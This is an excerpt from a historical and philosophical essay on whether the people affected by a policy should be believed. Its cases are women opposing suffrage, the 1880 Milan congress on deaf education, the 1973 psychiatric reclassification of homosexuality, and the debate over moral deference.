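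The canvass at Hawkhurst, in Kent, avoided some of these problems. Representatives of both sides ran it together and audited the figures, and neither side was allowed to argue with the people it asked. Women with the local vote opposed women's suffrage by 70 to 11, and the wives of male voters opposed it by 357 to 40. These are probably the most trustworthy numbers from any of the canvasses, but Hawkhurst was unusual because it had the League's first branch, which Harrison ran. She had told the council in 1908 that she had worked hard there and found all the working women on her side, and that she had also found "strange ignorance as to what the vote meant and implied". By the time of the canvass, her branch had been explaining the vote there for more than two years.

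Together, the canvasses make it plausible that most British women with the local vote were not asking for the parliamentary vote in 1910. They are much weaker evidence that most of these women wanted to keep it from other women, and they provide little evidence about women without the local vote. Lord Weardale told a League meeting that he had never received a request for the vote from the mill women in his old constituency in the North of England. But Harrison admitted that some women workers in the North "ardently desire the vote", though she thought their numbers small.

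### The Massachusetts referendum of 1895

Massachusetts came closer than Britain to letting women say for themselves whether they wanted the vote. In 1895 its legislature put a nonbinding question on the November ballot: "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?" Anyone qualified to vote for school committees could take part, including women who registered.

The 1895 vote put women who opposed suffrage in an awkward position, because they could vote against it only by registering as voters. The Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016) reports that some women in Concord did so. The remonstrants advised women to stay at home instead, and announced beforehand that women's silence at the polls "will not mean consent, but opposition or indifference". Some suffragists also wanted a boycott, because they expected nothing useful from a vote with no legal force.

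| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86,970 | 186,976 |
| Women | 22,204 | 861 |
| Total | 109,174 | 187,837 |

Both sides claimed victory. Suffragists pointed out that 96 percent of the women who voted had said yes. Antis pointed to the women who had not voted. Ellen Burrill, in Bernbaum's collection, estimated that about 622,000 Massachusetts women could have registered for the school vote in 1914. Fewer were eligible in 1895, but the 23,065 who voted that year were still only about 4 or 5 percent of them. A month after the referendum, Lowell and Saunders, the leaders of a men's anti-suffrage group, published an analysis of the result, *The woman suffrage vote*. Women antis in Albany, New York, later reprinted it. *No woman suffrage vote*, another leaflet from the same period, argued that women would not get the vote until most of them wanted it.

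The 861 votes against are almost useless for estimating how many women were opposed, because the antis had asked their supporters not to vote. The low turnout is also hard to interpret. Some women stayed away at the antis' request, others did not care, and some may have wanted the vote but saw no point in registering for a referendum that could not give it to them. Registering also took some nerve. A local paper praised the "five brave ladies" of South Acton who had faced the registrars and answered their questions.

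The remonstrants had also chosen to count every absent woman as opposed or indifferent, so by their rule any turnout below half would prove that most women did not want the vote. Turnout rarely reaches half when voters have to register specially for a single advisory question. The referendum shows that only a small minority of women wanted the municipal vote enough to register and vote, but not how the rest divided between opposition, indifference and mild support.

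Antis read other abstentions the same way. Burrill reported that only 45,820 women, about 7 percent of those eligible, voted for school committees in 1914. The suffragist Alice Stone Blackwell replied that women registered and voted when a contest was exciting, and that their names then stayed on the register for years. In Britain, Sir William Robson, the attorney general, thought women who did not vote in local elections were content to leave such fights to men. Yet by Burrill's own figures, fewer than half of the men on the state's assessment rolls voted in the 1914 state election, and nobody took this as evidence that the rest wanted to lose the right.

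By 1913 the two sides had switched positions, and suffragists worked against a bill in the Massachusetts legislature that would have let women vote yes or no on their own suffrage. Bernbaum wrote that they were afraid an official count would reveal how few they were. He may have been right, but suffragists had also learned in 1895 that their opponents would use a low turnout against them.

Only men voted in the state's next referendum on women's suffrage, in 1915, and they rejected suffrage by 295,939 votes to about 162,000. Bernbaum thought one main reason was that the men had discovered that "nine women out of ten did not want to vote". He reached this figure by noting that suffrage groups claimed the support of only 5 to 10 percent of women, and counting all the others as women who did not believe in suffrage. The same method would give the antis even less support, since their 36,761 members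 were about 3.4 percent of the state's women of voting age.

### Who the leaders were and what they could lose

The suffragette leader Charlotte Despard described the anti-suffragists as "duchesses, countesses, heiresses, and wives and daughters of millionaires". The *Review* replied that charwomen and mill hands had signed the petition. Both descriptions were partly true, since Despard was describing the leaders and the *Review* the signers. The League's first executive committee included two countesses and several other titled women. In Boston, the thirteen remonstrants of 1882 came from old and wealthy families, and their husbands were legislators, professors, doctors, lawyers and businessmen. By 1915 the Massachusetts association also had cooks, housemaids and shopkeepers among its members, but its leadership still centred on Brookline and Cambridge.

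These leaders already had political influence. George Crocker, a state senator whose wife and daughter sat on the Boston committee, told the remonstrants that unless they sent in petitions, they might wake up to find that the legislature had given women the municipal vote. Beatrice Chamberlain, a member of the League's committee, was the daughter of one leading politician and the sister of another. Women's suffrage would give a woman in her position one vote, the same as her housemaid. The National Park Service notes that fear of sharing political power with immigrant, Black and working-class women often lay behind the antis' arguments. The *Review* raised this issue in 1909, when it teased Conservative suffragists, who had objected to a bill for universal suffrage, that they would be "outnumbered by their housemaids".

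A witness can have an interest in the outcome and still be honest. When Lady Jersey said that women could serve the country without the vote, she was probably right about herself, but she was a poor witness to whether a laundress had the same opportunities. Suffragists had interests too. Some of their bills would have given the vote mainly to women with property, and Harrison observed that most suffragettes in a recent court case were professional women or had no occupation. Each side accused the other of being too privileged to speak for ordinary women, but neither had asked a fair sample of them.

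Some anti-suffragists had no powerful husband. Edith Melvin of Concord was the only child of a disabled Civil War veteran and had to earn her own living after he died. By 1916 she had worked in a law office for more than twenty years. She paid taxes and had no male relative to represent her in politics, which was the situation suffragists complained about. Yet she wrote that she had never seen a point at which the ballot "would have been of the slightest help to me".

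Melvin's account of her own life is credible, and it cannot be explained by a fear of losing the influence a wife had through her husband. But she also wrote about the "instability of the female mind" and said that most working women could not study politics properly without harming their work. She had never applied to become a lawyer because she did not believe in women lawyers. Her experience was evidence that one capable woman could manage without the vote, but it gave her no special knowledge of what millions of other women could understand.

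A few antis had different reasons for their opposition. Boston newspapers mentioned an African American women's anti-suffrage organization in 1913. The National Park Service writes that some Black women shared the belief in separate spheres, while others expected that racism would keep them from voting even if the law changed. The second group objected that the reform would leave them out, which is no reason to think that women should not vote. A count of women for and against suffrage would still have grouped them with Lady Jersey's American friends.

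### Declining a right and refusing it to others

Suffragists replied to women who did not want the vote that they need not use it. A woman who turns down a right for herself gives up only her own, while one who campaigns against it also decides for other women. The two are easy to confuse when a speaker says that "women do not want the vote", as though all women wanted the same thing. The same distinction applied to sterilization, which some patients wanted for themselves.

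This reply is a problem for the antis' central claim. If nine women in ten did not want to vote, giving women the vote would leave those nine free to stay at home, while withholding it would stop the tenth from voting. The larger the uninterested majority, the less difference its interest makes to the tenth woman's case. Her case depends on how much the other nine would lose if she could vote.

The antis thought they would lose a great deal if women got the vote. Bernbaum wrote that a woman soon saw through the "suffrage fallacy" that only those who wanted to vote would have to, and that she could not honourably accept the privilege without the obligation. Burrill said it would become the duty of all women to vote regularly, in primaries as well as elections. On this view, a conscientious woman who declined to vote would be neglecting a duty she had not had before.

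There was some truth in this, but the law would not have punished a woman for not voting, and plenty of men already neglected the duty. The anti-suffragists' better argument was that other women's votes would affect her even if she never voted. If only enthusiasts voted, politicians would treat their opinions as the opinions of women in general, so a woman who opposed suffrage would have to vote in self-defence. Harrison said that most women would "strongly object to be represented by the agitating women".

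George argued that equality would also take away women's legal privileges. A woman who voted would have to serve on juries and help to keep order, and could no longer expect special protection from the law. Other antis feared that party politics would set husbands against wives, or that politicians would stop treating women's causes as non-partisan. Burgwin's treatment at the Commons was a small example of how one group of women could change how men behaved towards another.

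These arguments are consistent, and they explain why the antis did not think they were merely forcing their own taste on other people. Changing who can vote does affect everyone. But the same reasoning would have allowed rich men to keep poor men from voting, since each new voter makes the existing votes count for less. And once the argument is about effects on society, it matters much less whether a woman wants the vote. George accepted this, writing that suffrage was "not a question of what some women want or do not want", and that what mattered was how the average woman could best contribute to the general welfare. Her evidence on that question had to be weighed against everyone else's, including evidence from places where women already voted.

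The argument also assumed that all women had to share the burdens of the change, whereas the burdens of the existing law fell mainly on those who wanted to vote. Anti-suffragists could show that some women would be worse off in some respects, but they did not establish that a jury summons or a lost courtesy was as serious as having no say in the laws one had to obey.

### What women did once they could vote

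British women over 30 who met a property qualification gained the parliamentary vote in 1918, and women gained it on the same terms as men in 1928. Violet Markham, who had spoken at the League's crowded Kensington meeting in November 1908, stood for Parliament in 1918 and lost. In the United States, the Nineteenth Amendment ended women's exclusion from the vote in August 1920, although many southern states continued to keep Black women and men from the polls.

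Many former antis in Massachusetts registered to vote. One told *The Boston Globe* in September 1920 that she had not believed in suffrage, "but it's come". She said she was doing her political duty, as she had when she fought against the ballot. Her vote fits the antis' claim that conscientious women would feel obliged to use a vote they had not wanted, so it does not show that she had changed her mind. Supporters of the new voters used similar language. The National Park Service's *Boston Women in the 1920 Election* reproduces a window poster announcing that a woman in the house had registered, "thereby assuming responsibility of citizenship".

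The antis were also partly right about turnout. Records are incomplete, but estimates suggest that only about a third of eligible American women voted in 1920, roughly half the rate for men. According to the Pew Research Center, turnout among voting-age women did not catch up with men's until 1980. Some women who did not vote still disapproved of women voting. Pew quotes an Irish woman on Chicago's South Side in the 1920s who expected that "women will run, then ruin the world".

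Women's low turnout in 1920 is weak evidence of what they had wanted in 1895 or 1910, because voting is partly a habit and most of them had never had a chance to form it. It does make the antis' reports of widespread indifference more believable. The antis' predictions have held up worse. Ward had warned of a disaster for women and for England, and Lady Jersey had warned of broken homes. Millions of women who had not asked for the vote went years without using it, and other women voted without causing the harm the League had predicted.

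## Deaf education in 1880 and homosexuality in psychiatry in 1973

In September 1880 a congress of educators in Milan voted to replace sign language with speech in schools for the deaf. Hearing teachers had proposed this reform, and organized deaf people opposed it. In December 1973 the board of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from its list of mental disorders, a change that gay activists had demanded and many psychiatrists opposed. In both disputes the professionals had met many affected people, but mostly as pupils or patients.

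### The Milan congress

Nineteenth-century teachers of the deaf had two main methods. The abbé de l'Épée, who began teaching in Paris around 1760, used signs and writing. His German rival Samuel Heinicke taught deaf children to speak and read lips. By 1880 many supporters of speech, known as oralists, wanted a "pure oral method" that excluded signs. Others preferred a combined system, which taught speech to pupils who could learn it and kept signs for the rest.

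Edward Miner Gallaudet, one of the five American delegates at Milan, was the hearing son of a deaf mother and the head of a college for deaf students in Washington. He favoured the combined system and was on the losing side of the vote. In his report, *The Milan Convention* (1881), he wrote that oralists had controlled the congress from the start. The Pereire Society, which a rich banking family funded to promote the oral method, had dominated a small meeting in Paris in 1878. That meeting appointed a committee, which chose Milan, where two schools had concentrated on speech for ten years. The head of one of these schools, the abbé Giulio Tarra, became president of the congress.

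Gallaudet counted 164 members, of whom 87 were Italian and 56 French. The two Milan schools alone had 46 seats. The Americans had five, although by his count their schools taught more pupils than all the other members' schools combined.

The first resolution, which favored speech over signs, passed by 160 votes to 4. The second, which favored the pure oral method over combining speech and signs, passed by 150 to 16. These figures come from Deaf History - Europe's *Milan 1880*, but the second vote's total of 166 exceeds the number of members. Gallaudet mentioned opposition only from the Americans and one London headmaster.

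Some members voted against their own stated opinions. Most of the French delegates belonged to a Catholic teaching order, the Brothers of St. Gabriel, and many told colleagues privately that they could not teach without signs. Late in the debate, their inspector announced that he had converted to the pure oral method and thanked Eugène Pereire for paying for their journey. None of the brothers voted against the method.

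Deaf History - Europe names only one deaf delegate, the American James Denison. The British Deaf History Society says there were one or two, and other counts go as high as four. On any of these counts, deaf people had too few votes to affect the result.

### Why the oralists wanted to end signing

The oralists believed that speech would free deaf people from isolation. The first resolution called it superior "for restoring deaf-mutes to social life" and for giving them a better command of language. Susanna Hull, who ran a private school in London and had tried several methods, argued that signers could talk only to people who had learned signs, which limited their friendships, family life and above all religious life. B. St. John Ackers, an Englishman with a deaf daughter, reported that he could converse with people taught by speech but often could not understand what people taught by signs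 wrote. He thought their country's language remained foreign to the signers.

Tarra had taught religion in signs for years but gave them up after concluding that his pupils were learning "grossly material images" instead of the abstract ideas he intended. The second resolution added that using signs alongside speech damaged speech, lip-reading and "precision of ideas". If that was true, adding speech lessons while letting the children go on signing would not solve the problem.

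Gallaudet agreed that speech was better for pupils who could master it, given enough teachers and years, but he disagreed about how many could. Even Arthur Kinsey, a committed oralist who trained teachers near London, proposed in his paper for the congress that schools use signs with children who had poor sight, weak health or "defective brain power". Gallaudet pointed out that these categories could include a large share of deaf pupils.

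He also presented a witness of about forty from Natick, Massachusetts, who was born deaf and had never learned to speak. The man answered in writing that he had supported himself since leaving school and had many hearing friends, a good many of whom had learned the finger alphabet to talk to him. Gallaudet had chosen him and asked the questions, so the man's answers do not show how most signers lived, but they do refute Hull's claim that a person taught by signs must live among other signers.

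The delegates' main evidence from deaf people was a display by Milan pupils in the two days before the congress. The children answered questions aloud, without signs, and impressed most of the visitors. Gallaudet noticed that the questions closely followed a printed programme and that some children began answering before the examiner had finished. For most questions, the teachers chose which pupil would answer. They did not say which pupils had been born deaf and which had learned to talk before losing their hearing, so visitors could not tell how much of the speech the school had taught. Gallaudet's account does not mention anyone asking the children what they thought of the method.

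### Deaf teachers reply

Victor-Gomer Chambellan, a deaf man who had taught at the national schools in Bordeaux and Paris, answered the oralists in a pamphlet, *De l'importance incontestable du langage mimique dans l'enseignement des sourds-muets de naissance* (1884). He supported speech lessons for pupils who had some hearing, or who had lost it after about the age of four and could remember sounds. He argued that children born deaf needed signs to develop their minds at all. He had seen pupils repeat a questioner's words instead of answering, and others read aloud sentences they did not understand. He also wrote that children from schools that claimed to exclude signs used them more than speech.

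To show what signs could do, he signed the fable of the frog who tries to be as big as an ox, and two pupils wrote it down in French. Their wording differed, but both had followed the story, so they had understood him and were not copying. He chose his pupils, as the Milan teachers had, but he printed both texts so that readers could judge them.

Other parts of the pamphlet are weaker. Chambellan suspected that the Milan teachers had prepared their "marvels" long in advance. He told of a teacher who visited several foreign schools, returned two or three years later in different clothes, and found the same pupils performing. Chambellan did not name the teacher or the schools, so readers could not check the story as they had checked the names and places in Douglass's *Narrative*.

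Deaf people held their own international congress in Paris in July 1889, a hundred years after Épée's death. The edition of Chambellan's report, *Congrès international des sourds-muets de 1889*, counts 178 members from ten countries. Ernest Dusuzeau, its main organizer, had taught until 1886, when he had to retire at 46 because the oral method left no place for deaf teachers. He wrote in the invitation that the congress would discuss the lives of deaf adults, not teaching methods. The members discussed methods anyway and recommended using both speech and signs. Chambellan wrote in his preamble that nobody could deny that deaf people knew what suited them.

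Adolphe Bélanger, writing in a French journal for teachers of the deaf, did deny it. He accepted that they had a right to look after their own interests, but thought they had misjudged how to teach deaf children. He said that all of them had learned through signs, and that a congress of people taught purely by speech might reach a different conclusion.

His point about selection was fair. People often prefer the kind of schooling they had, and those who could travel to a congress in Paris had probably done better than most. The British deaf association wrote to the organizers that most deaf people in Britain had shown little interest in joining. But hearing teachers had never had to follow a conversation by lip-reading, and they stood to benefit from a method that only they could teach.

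Bélanger was asking for evidence from orally taught adults, which the Milan congress claimed it already had. Its sixth resolution cited "numerous inquiries" among former pupils, who had answered questions clearly and read their questioners' lips with ease. These inquiries tested how well the former pupils spoke, not whether they would have chosen to learn without signs. The psychologist Alfred Binet later studied the effects of the pure oral method on deaf children's intelligence. According to La Vie des idées (2022), he found it ineffective and recommended using it less. Binet had no career in signing to protect, and his conclusion supports the deaf teachers on the factual question of whether the method worked.

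### From Milan to Vancouver

The congress had no power to make law, but schools in many countries adopted its programme. In France the change drove deaf teachers out of the profession. This removed the adults best able to see what deaf children were missing in class, and made it easier for hearing teachers to treat the deaf teachers' objections as complaints from outside. *Congresso de Paris (1900)*, by Rodrigues et al., examines a later congress, held in Paris in 1900, where deaf members had a separate section.

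American schools changed less. A convention in California resolved that every school should try to teach every pupil to speak, and should stop only when the results plainly did not justify the work. Gallaudet thought this resolution was broad enough for teachers on both sides to accept. Under it, schools would find out whether each child could learn to speak, which was close to what Chambellan had asked for.

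Campaigners failed to get later congresses to reject the Milan resolutions, including at Hamburg in 1980. A new campaign began in 2008 and demanded a formal apology, according to the World Federation of the Deaf's *21st International Congress on the Education of the Deaf (ICED)* (2011). The congress met in Vancouver in July 2010. In a joint statement, ICED's *A New Era* (2010), its organizing committee and the deaf community of British Columbia rejected the resolutions that had kept sign languages out of schools and said they "sincerely regret the detrimental effects" of Milan. efsli (2011), a European interpreters' organization, reported that the campaigners had considered both an apology and an expression of regret, and accepted the latter because the statement was not a legal document.

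The Vancouver statement blames the resolutions for removing sign languages from schools "around the world". This overstates their effect, since many American schools kept signing and some European schools had turned to speech before 1880. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Declaration of the 24th International Congress on the Education of the Deaf* (2025), which participants adopted at the congress in Rome, describes the main harm as "systematic language deprivation". A deaf child who cannot follow speech and is not taught to sign may spend years without full access to any language. Chambellan made much the same claim in 1884, when he wrote that taking away signs would leave children in ignorance.

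### Why psychiatrists heard mainly from patients

The American Psychiatric Association's first diagnostic manual, published in 1952, called homosexuality a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second, in 1968, called it a "sexual deviation". Sigmund Freud thought it was not an illness, but most psychoanalysts of the next generation disagreed. The psychiatrist Jack Drescher explains in *Out of DSM* (2015) that these later analysts based their theories largely on people who came to them for treatment, and that some other studies used prisoners.

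Psychiatrists can be badly misled if they judge gay men in general by the ones they treat. Suppose 10,000 gay men live in a city, and 1,000 of them have serious psychological problems. If half of those 1,000 see a psychiatrist, and 1 percent of the other 9,000 do, the city's psychiatrists will see 590 gay men. Of these, 500, or about 85 percent, will have serious problems, compared with 10 percent of all gay men in the city.

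Heterosexual patients were troubled too, but psychiatrists also knew heterosexual people as friends, neighbours and colleagues. A gay man who was doing well had good reason to hide his homosexuality, because he could lose his job or go to prison. So psychiatrists could hear honest testimony from gay patients and still reach a false conclusion about gay people in general. They could also mistake the cause of a patient's distress, since a man who said being gay made him miserable might have been describing how others treated him.

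The biologist Alfred Kinsey and his colleagues surveyed thousands of people who were not psychiatric patients, and reported in 1948 that 37 percent of men had had some homosexual experience. Researchers now think his figures were too high, and even a common condition can be unhealthy. But his work cast doubt on psychiatrists' belief that homosexuality was extremely rare, and therefore on how well they knew the people they were describing.

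The psychologist Evelyn Hooker tested the claim of illness more directly. In a study published in 1957, she gave psychological tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Sixty people are too few to estimate how common mental illness was in either group, but a small group of healthy gay men is enough to disprove the belief, held by many psychiatrists, that all gay men were severely disturbed.

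### Kameny, Gittings and Fryer

American psychiatrists mostly ignored this research until activists forced them to discuss it. At the American Psychiatric Association's 1970 annual meeting, protesters interrupted a talk on aversion therapy, which tries to make a patient associate homosexual desire with something unpleasant. They also disrupted the 1971 meeting. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets*, conclude that the protests, rather than any single discovery, set off the review of the diagnosis.

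Not all gay people agreed with the protesters. Some earlier gay organizations had accepted that homosexuality was an illness and had worked with doctors who tried to cure it. They preferred being called sick to being called immoral. This was a preference between two bad options, like a slave's praise for a milder master.

The association responded to the protests by inviting activists to speak. In 1971 Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings, who were gay and not seeking treatment, explained on a panel called "Gay is Good" how the diagnosis stigmatized and harmed people like them. Drescher writes that many of the psychiatrists were hearing this for the first time.

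Kameny and Gittings returned in 1972 with John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, who described the discrimination that gay psychiatrists faced. He appeared in disguise as "Dr. H. Anonymous" because he could have lost his career if colleagues had recognized him. Like Douglass before 1845, he withheld his name for safety, which made his story harder to check. But his need for a disguise supported what he said about discrimination. He was also evidence against the theory that all gay people were ill, since he had trained and practised among people who claimed they could recognize the illness.

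The activists also told the association about the sex researchers' work. A psychiatrist who doubted Kameny's account of his own mental health could read Hooker, who had compared gay and heterosexual men on the same tests.

### The decisions of 1973 and 1974

The association then had to decide what a mental disorder was. Robert Spitzer, who led the subcommittee reviewing the question, compared the conditions in the manual and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or generally made it harder to function in society, whereas homosexuality did not. This definition made gay people's testimony directly relevant, because they could say whether they were distressed and whether they were managing at work. Their testimony could not show that the definition was right, and psychiatrists who regarded heterosexuality as the biological norm had no reason to accept it.

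The committee responsible for the manual agreed with Spitzer, and other committees approved its recommendation. On December 15, 1973, the board voted to remove the diagnosis. Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a vote of the whole membership. About 10,000 psychiatrists voted in 1974, and 58 percent supported the board.

Opponents complained that a vote could not decide a scientific question. Drescher replies that the opponents had asked for the vote themselves, and that members were voting on whether to uphold the board's decision. The vote is still poor evidence about homosexuality, since a psychiatrist might have voted to uphold the decision because the research persuaded him or because he wanted the protests to stop. Hooker's results, which did not depend on the vote, had been in print for sixteen years before the board acted, so the activists' main contribution was probably to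 make psychiatrists take the results seriously.

The board also kept part of the old approach by adding a new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were distressed by their attraction to the same sex and wanted to change. A patient's homosexuality could therefore still count as an illness if he wanted to change it, whatever his reasons. Critics asked whether psychiatrists should also diagnose people of colour who were unhappy about their race. The association renamed the diagnosis in 1980 and dropped it in 1987.

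### Spitzer's study of people who said they had changed

Spitzer later studied whether therapy could change a person's sexual orientation by interviewing 200 men and women who said it had changed theirs from homosexual to heterosexual. He presented the results to the association in 2001 and published them in 2003. According to Queerty (2012), he reported that 66 percent of the men and 44 percent of the women had achieved "good heterosexual functioning". Many people took the study as proof that the therapy worked, and Spitzer's role in 1973 made it hard to dismiss him as hostile to gay people.

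The study included only people who reported success. Two hundred successes would be impressive if 400 people had tried therapy, but if 40,000 had tried it, only one in 200 would have succeeded. Spitzer could not tell from his interviews which was closer to the truth. His study also excluded people like the journalist Gabriel Arana, who wrote in 2012 about his own unhappy experience of such therapy. It had the same basic fault as the old case reports, in which psychiatrists drew conclusions about all gay people from those who wanted treatment.

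The participants also had reasons to say, and to believe, that they had changed. *Attempts To Change Sexual Orientation* describes them as highly religious, and many had presumably spent years trying to become heterosexual. Someone who admitted failure could have lost the approval of a family or a church. A man might also have sincerely called himself heterosexual because he had married and stopped having sex with men, even though his attractions had changed little. Researchers could not separate these possibilities by interviewing participants about the past, because nobody had measured the participants' attractions before therapy began. The satisfaction surveys of sterilized patients had a similar weakness.

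In 2012 Spitzer wrote to the journal that he now thought his critics were largely right. He wrote that the study's "fatal flaw" was that he could not tell whether the reports of change were true, and that his reasons for ruling out self-deception and lying had been unconvincing. At most, he wrote, the study answered the question of how people in such therapy described their own changes, which he called "not very interesting". He apologized to gay people, especially those who had wasted time on the therapy because of his claims. The journal did not retract the paper, as Retraction Watch reported in *Controversial homosexuality “reparative therapy” paper staying put despite author’s regrets*.

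Supporters of the therapy could ask why psychiatrists should have believed Kameny and Fryer but not these 200 people, since all of them were describing their own lives. One reason is that other evidence supported the activists. Hooker had tested gay men who were not patients, whereas nobody had tested Spitzer's participants before and after therapy. Fryer also risked his career by speaking, while many of the participants were saying what the people around them hoped to hear.

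The two groups also made different kinds of claim. Kameny could know from his own life that he was gay and was not ill. Spitzer's participants could know that they were now happily married, or that they rarely thought about men any more, but they could not know from experience alone that therapy had caused this, because they could not see how their lives would have gone without it.

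## Philosophical arguments for and against deferring to the affected

In 1973 psychiatrists could check what gay activists told them against Hooker's tests. Hearers often have no such check, or have to act before anyone has run one. Philosophers disagree about whether hearers should then accept what affected people say about right and wrong. Some argue from history that moral reasoning goes badly when the people it concerns have no part in it. Others argue that outsiders have a duty to defer because they lack the experience needed to judge, though a person can accept the first argument and still reject this one.

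### Anderson's argument from power

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, has worked out the historical argument in most detail. Its central idea is contention, which Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, describes as challenging the moral and legal principles that govern how people treat one another. Contention can take the form of argument, but also of a lawsuit, a protest or a revolution. Her case has four steps:

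1. People who hold power over others, and do not have to answer for it, tend to confuse what they want with what is right.
2. Argument alone does little to correct this.
3. Contention by the people under their power does correct it, at least partly.
4. Moral conclusions that a society reaches through such contention therefore deserve more confidence than those it reaches without it.

One of her examples for the first step is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who thought that slavery violated universal rights but wanted to end it over several decades. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet imagined that slaves freed all at once would take revenge and that the plantation economy would collapse. He also thought that their former masters, despite their cruelty, could teach them to handle freedom. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast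 interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because anything less violated their rights. A reader with no opinion about slavery could notice that he applied the same principle immediately to women but gradually to slaves, although Condorcet might have answered that nobody expected women to respond to equal rights with violence.

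The second step rests on the long debate between abolitionists and slaveholders, who both accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God but disagreed about what these required. Asking a slaveholder to put himself in a slave's place did not help much either. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, describes an ancient slaveholder who knows that slavery is a horrible fate and that he would have suffered it himself if his side had lost the war. He still does not think that keeping slaves is wrong. If many slaveholders were like him, accurate first-hand reports alone would not have changed their minds.

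Anderson thinks contention succeeds where argument fails because the powerful "won't really listen to reason" while they can still routinely get their way. Contention also gives them information. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves ran away, broke tools and fought back, and the authorities responded with some concessions, such as free Saturday afternoons and a right to make formal complaints of abuse. Black soldiers weakened the belief that Black people were unfit for freedom. White abolitionists tended to offer pity and protection, and Black abolitionists told them that the goal was full legal and political rights.

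Escape was also a form of testimony. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves lived better than free workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south in large numbers to become slaves. The slaves took great risks to leave, and no law stopped poor New Englanders from offering themselves to planters. Escapes also avoid a problem with interviews, in which people may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear.

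### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

It would be circular to argue that contention is reliable because it led to abolition, and that abolition was right because contention led to it. A slaveholder could defend slavery with a similarly circular argument. Anderson therefore asks how we can know that abolition was a case of moral learning "without begging the question in favor of our current beliefs".

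Anderson's answer is to judge the method before the result. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who has received the drug, so their hopes cannot affect what they report. Researchers can see that this is an improvement before they know whether the drug works. Similarly, she told the Prindle Institute for Ethics, moral conclusions deserve more confidence when people reach them after correcting for the bias of power, though they may still be false.

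For this to work, we must be able to detect the bias without first assuming that slavery was wrong. To some extent we can. We can establish as a fact that an owner could whip a slave and the slave could not whip him back. We can also see inconsistency in what people said. After emancipation, white observers admired men who were their own masters, but called freed people lazy when they left the plantations to farm for themselves.

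The comparison with drug trials is also weaker because blinding removes an influence on people's judgment, while contention adds one. A shopkeeper who gives in to a boycott may have learned something about justice, or he may only want his customers back. People can also organize boycotts for bad causes.

Anderson's reply depends on her contractualism, the view that right principles are those that everyone could accept together. On this view, mass resistance is direct evidence about morality because it shows that many people do not accept the rules they live under. But slaveholders also refused to accept abolition, and fought a war over it. To discount their refusal, Anderson has to return to her first step and say that power had corrupted their judgment. Her argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about power, which a reader who doubts contractualism can still accept.

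The philosopher Nicholas Smyth sets a stricter test in *A genealogy of emancipatory values* (2020). He says that a history of moral progress should contain signs of progress that a person could recognize without already sharing its moral outlook. People who know nothing of modern medical theory can see that patients now live longer, and he looks for something similar in morals. He argues that belief in natural hierarchies has flourished where people were poor and isolated and had little chance to express their inner lives, and that opposition to domination spread as they became able to read, travel and organize. He says that no other kind of knowledge grows when people cannot use their ordinary capacities, so it would be strange if moral knowledge did.

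Smyth calls his history a sketch and his conclusion cautious. Hammond is a difficult case for him because he was rich, well read and well connected, though his society kept millions of people illiterate. Smyth also rejects the common view that self-interest distorts moral belief, since angry self-interest drove many revolts against oppression. This seems to contradict Anderson, but the two can largely agree if the distortion comes from being able to ignore other people. Slaves and owners both had a great deal at stake in slavery, but only the owners could refuse to listen to the other group.

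### Too few cases

Anderson draws her conclusions mainly from Atlantic slavery, which is a narrow base for a theory of how societies learn. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) covers Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and finds that in each country freed people, by contesting the terms of their work, won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. Comparing three countries helps, but they had similar plantations and racial hierarchies. Nearly everyone now also agrees with the freed people, so finding out whether contention makes moral conclusions more reliable would require looking at subordinate groups that fought hard for something mistaken as well.

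Some reforms have not required those they protect to fight for them. Young children and animals, for example, did not organize to demand the laws that protect them from cruelty. These laws would be hard to explain if only mass resistance by the affected could correct moral error.

The philosopher Agnes Tam argues that Anderson's theory does not fit one of Anderson's own main examples, the campaign that led Parliament to abolish the British slave trade in 1807. Most of the campaigners were white Britons. Olaudah Equiano, Ottobah Cugoano and other former slaves formed a group called the Sons of Africa, but they were a small minority. Slaves also rebelled in the colonies, but Tam argues that slaves have rebelled throughout history, so their rebellions cannot explain why the breakthrough came during the twenty years of the campaign.

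She also thinks that most Britons already knew slavery was wrong. Politicians rarely defended the slave trade as just and instead argued that the country needed the money. On her account, the obstacle was a social norm in which people went along with the trade because they expected one another to, and campaigners changed that norm by making the trade a matter of national honour.

If Tam is right, a society can end a bad practice without the victims participating equally. Her example is weaker evidence against the claim that power biases judgment, because by her own account the British public was not making much of a moral mistake, so the victims had little to correct. Anderson's theory applies best where the people deciding sincerely believe that a bad practice is good, as many American slaveholders did.

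### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Anderson wants the powerful to face the people they have wronged and then reason better, whereas deferring means accepting the moral verdict itself on someone else's word. Harman defends deference with the case of Mark, a professor who thinks Black students at his wealthy university were silly to occupy the president's office. Nathan, one of the students, tells him that people say "little racist things" to them every day and that the occupation was right. Harman thinks Mark can come to know from Nathan's testimony that it was right.

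Nathan gives Mark both a report of the remarks and a verdict on whether the occupation was justified. He is an excellent source on the remarks, but the verdict also depends on whether the students had tried other means, which he probably knows, and on how the occupation harmed other people, which he may not know. Harman claims only that such testimony sometimes gives knowledge. In her clearest example, a lecturer asks an experienced colleague about a struggling student, and the colleague replies in a one-line email that it would be wrong to fail him. The colleague has good judgment but is not the person affected. The example supports moral deference in general, but does not show that being affected makes a person worth deferring to.

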